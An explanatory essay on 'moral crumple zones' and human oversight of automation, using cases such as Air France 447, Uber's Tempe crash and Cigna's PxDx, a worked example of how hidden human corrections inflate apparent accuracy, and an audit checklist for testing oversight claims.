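A person with little control over a system can still be held responsible for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

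One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over just when the information they had was confusing.

A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The safety driver had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when they monitor automation.

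Cigna's medical directors are a less clear example. Other people had designed PxDx, and the company sent the directors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they cleared cases, but the directors' names appeared on the denial letters and in the press. However, they were doctors who chose to sign, and they could see how little time they were spending. Elish's idea is a good reason to ask who designed the job, but not everyone who accepts such a job is blameless.

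Users can't blame hidden workers they don't know about. If a worker gets a drive-thru order wrong, the customer will probably blame the AI. But the company knows who entered the order, and can discipline that worker while describing the mistake to outsiders as human error.

### Whose accuracy is it?

Hidden corrections also make it hard to know how good the software is. Suppose a machine handles 1,000 insurance claims and gets 800 right. People then silently catch and correct three quarters of its 200 errors, or 150 of them. Customers receive 950 correct decisions, so the product appears to be 95% accurate:

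accuracy of the pair = machine's accuracy + share of cases it gets wrong × share of errors people catch

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.95

The machine and the people together are 95% accurate. If the company removes the people because the product is "95% accurate", accuracy will fall to 80%, and wrong decisions will rise from 50 to 200 per 1,000.

The change in safety could be even larger. Suppose 10 of the 200 errors are dangerous, and people catch nine of those because dangerous errors tend to look strange. Without the people, errors become four times as common overall, and dangerous errors become ten times as common.

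This example assumes that people never change a correct decision to a wrong one. If they wrongly changed 2% of the machine's 800 correct decisions, they would add 16 errors, and combined accuracy would be 93.4%. Removing the people would improve accuracy only if they wrongly changed more than about 19% of the correct decisions.

Other combinations can produce similar results:

| Machine's accuracy alone | Errors people catch | Accuracy customers see |
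|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 95% |
| 95% | None | 95% |
| 90% | 40% | 94% |

The last row shows how a more accurate machine can lead to worse service. It makes half as many errors as the machine in the first row, but people trust it more and catch a smaller share of them. Customers benefit from the improvement only if people still catch at least half of the machine's errors.

A company can avoid this confusion by recording the machine's answers before anyone corrects them, then comparing both the original and corrected answers with the right ones. It also needs to repeat the test when it changes the number of staff or their workload, because people who catch three quarters of errors at 100 claims a day may catch far fewer at 1,000.

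### How to check a claim of oversight

Users can see very little of this. A Cigna patient got a signed letter, while the lawyers suing the company have received nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Regulators, auditors and business customers can ask for much less than that and still learn a lot:

| What to check | A good answer | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The original case as well as the machine's recommendation | A list of results to approve |
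| Time per case | How long both quick and slow reviews take | An average of a few seconds, or targets that reward speed |
| Authority to stop | Who can halt the system, and when they last did | Staff who need permission or suffer for causing delays |
| Overrides | A log of the machine's answer, the change and the reason | Records of the final answer only |
| Intervention rate | A count of everyone who can change the result, including contractors | A count that covers only some of the staff |

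If reviewers change only 1% of a machine's decisions, the machine may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be approving almost everything. An auditor can test the reviewers by secretly adding cases with known errors. If they catch 30 out of 40, they probably catch between about 60% and 86% of similar errors. If they catch only two, the low override rate isn't evidence that the machine is accurate.

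*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a trade-off between simple checklists, which may not show whether oversight works, and realistic tests, which take more resources and depend heavily on context. A checklist can expose some empty claims of oversight, such as when a human review lasts only 1.2 seconds. A company that says its staff make a system safe should also have to test how many errors they catch in normal working conditions, at the speed it expects of them.
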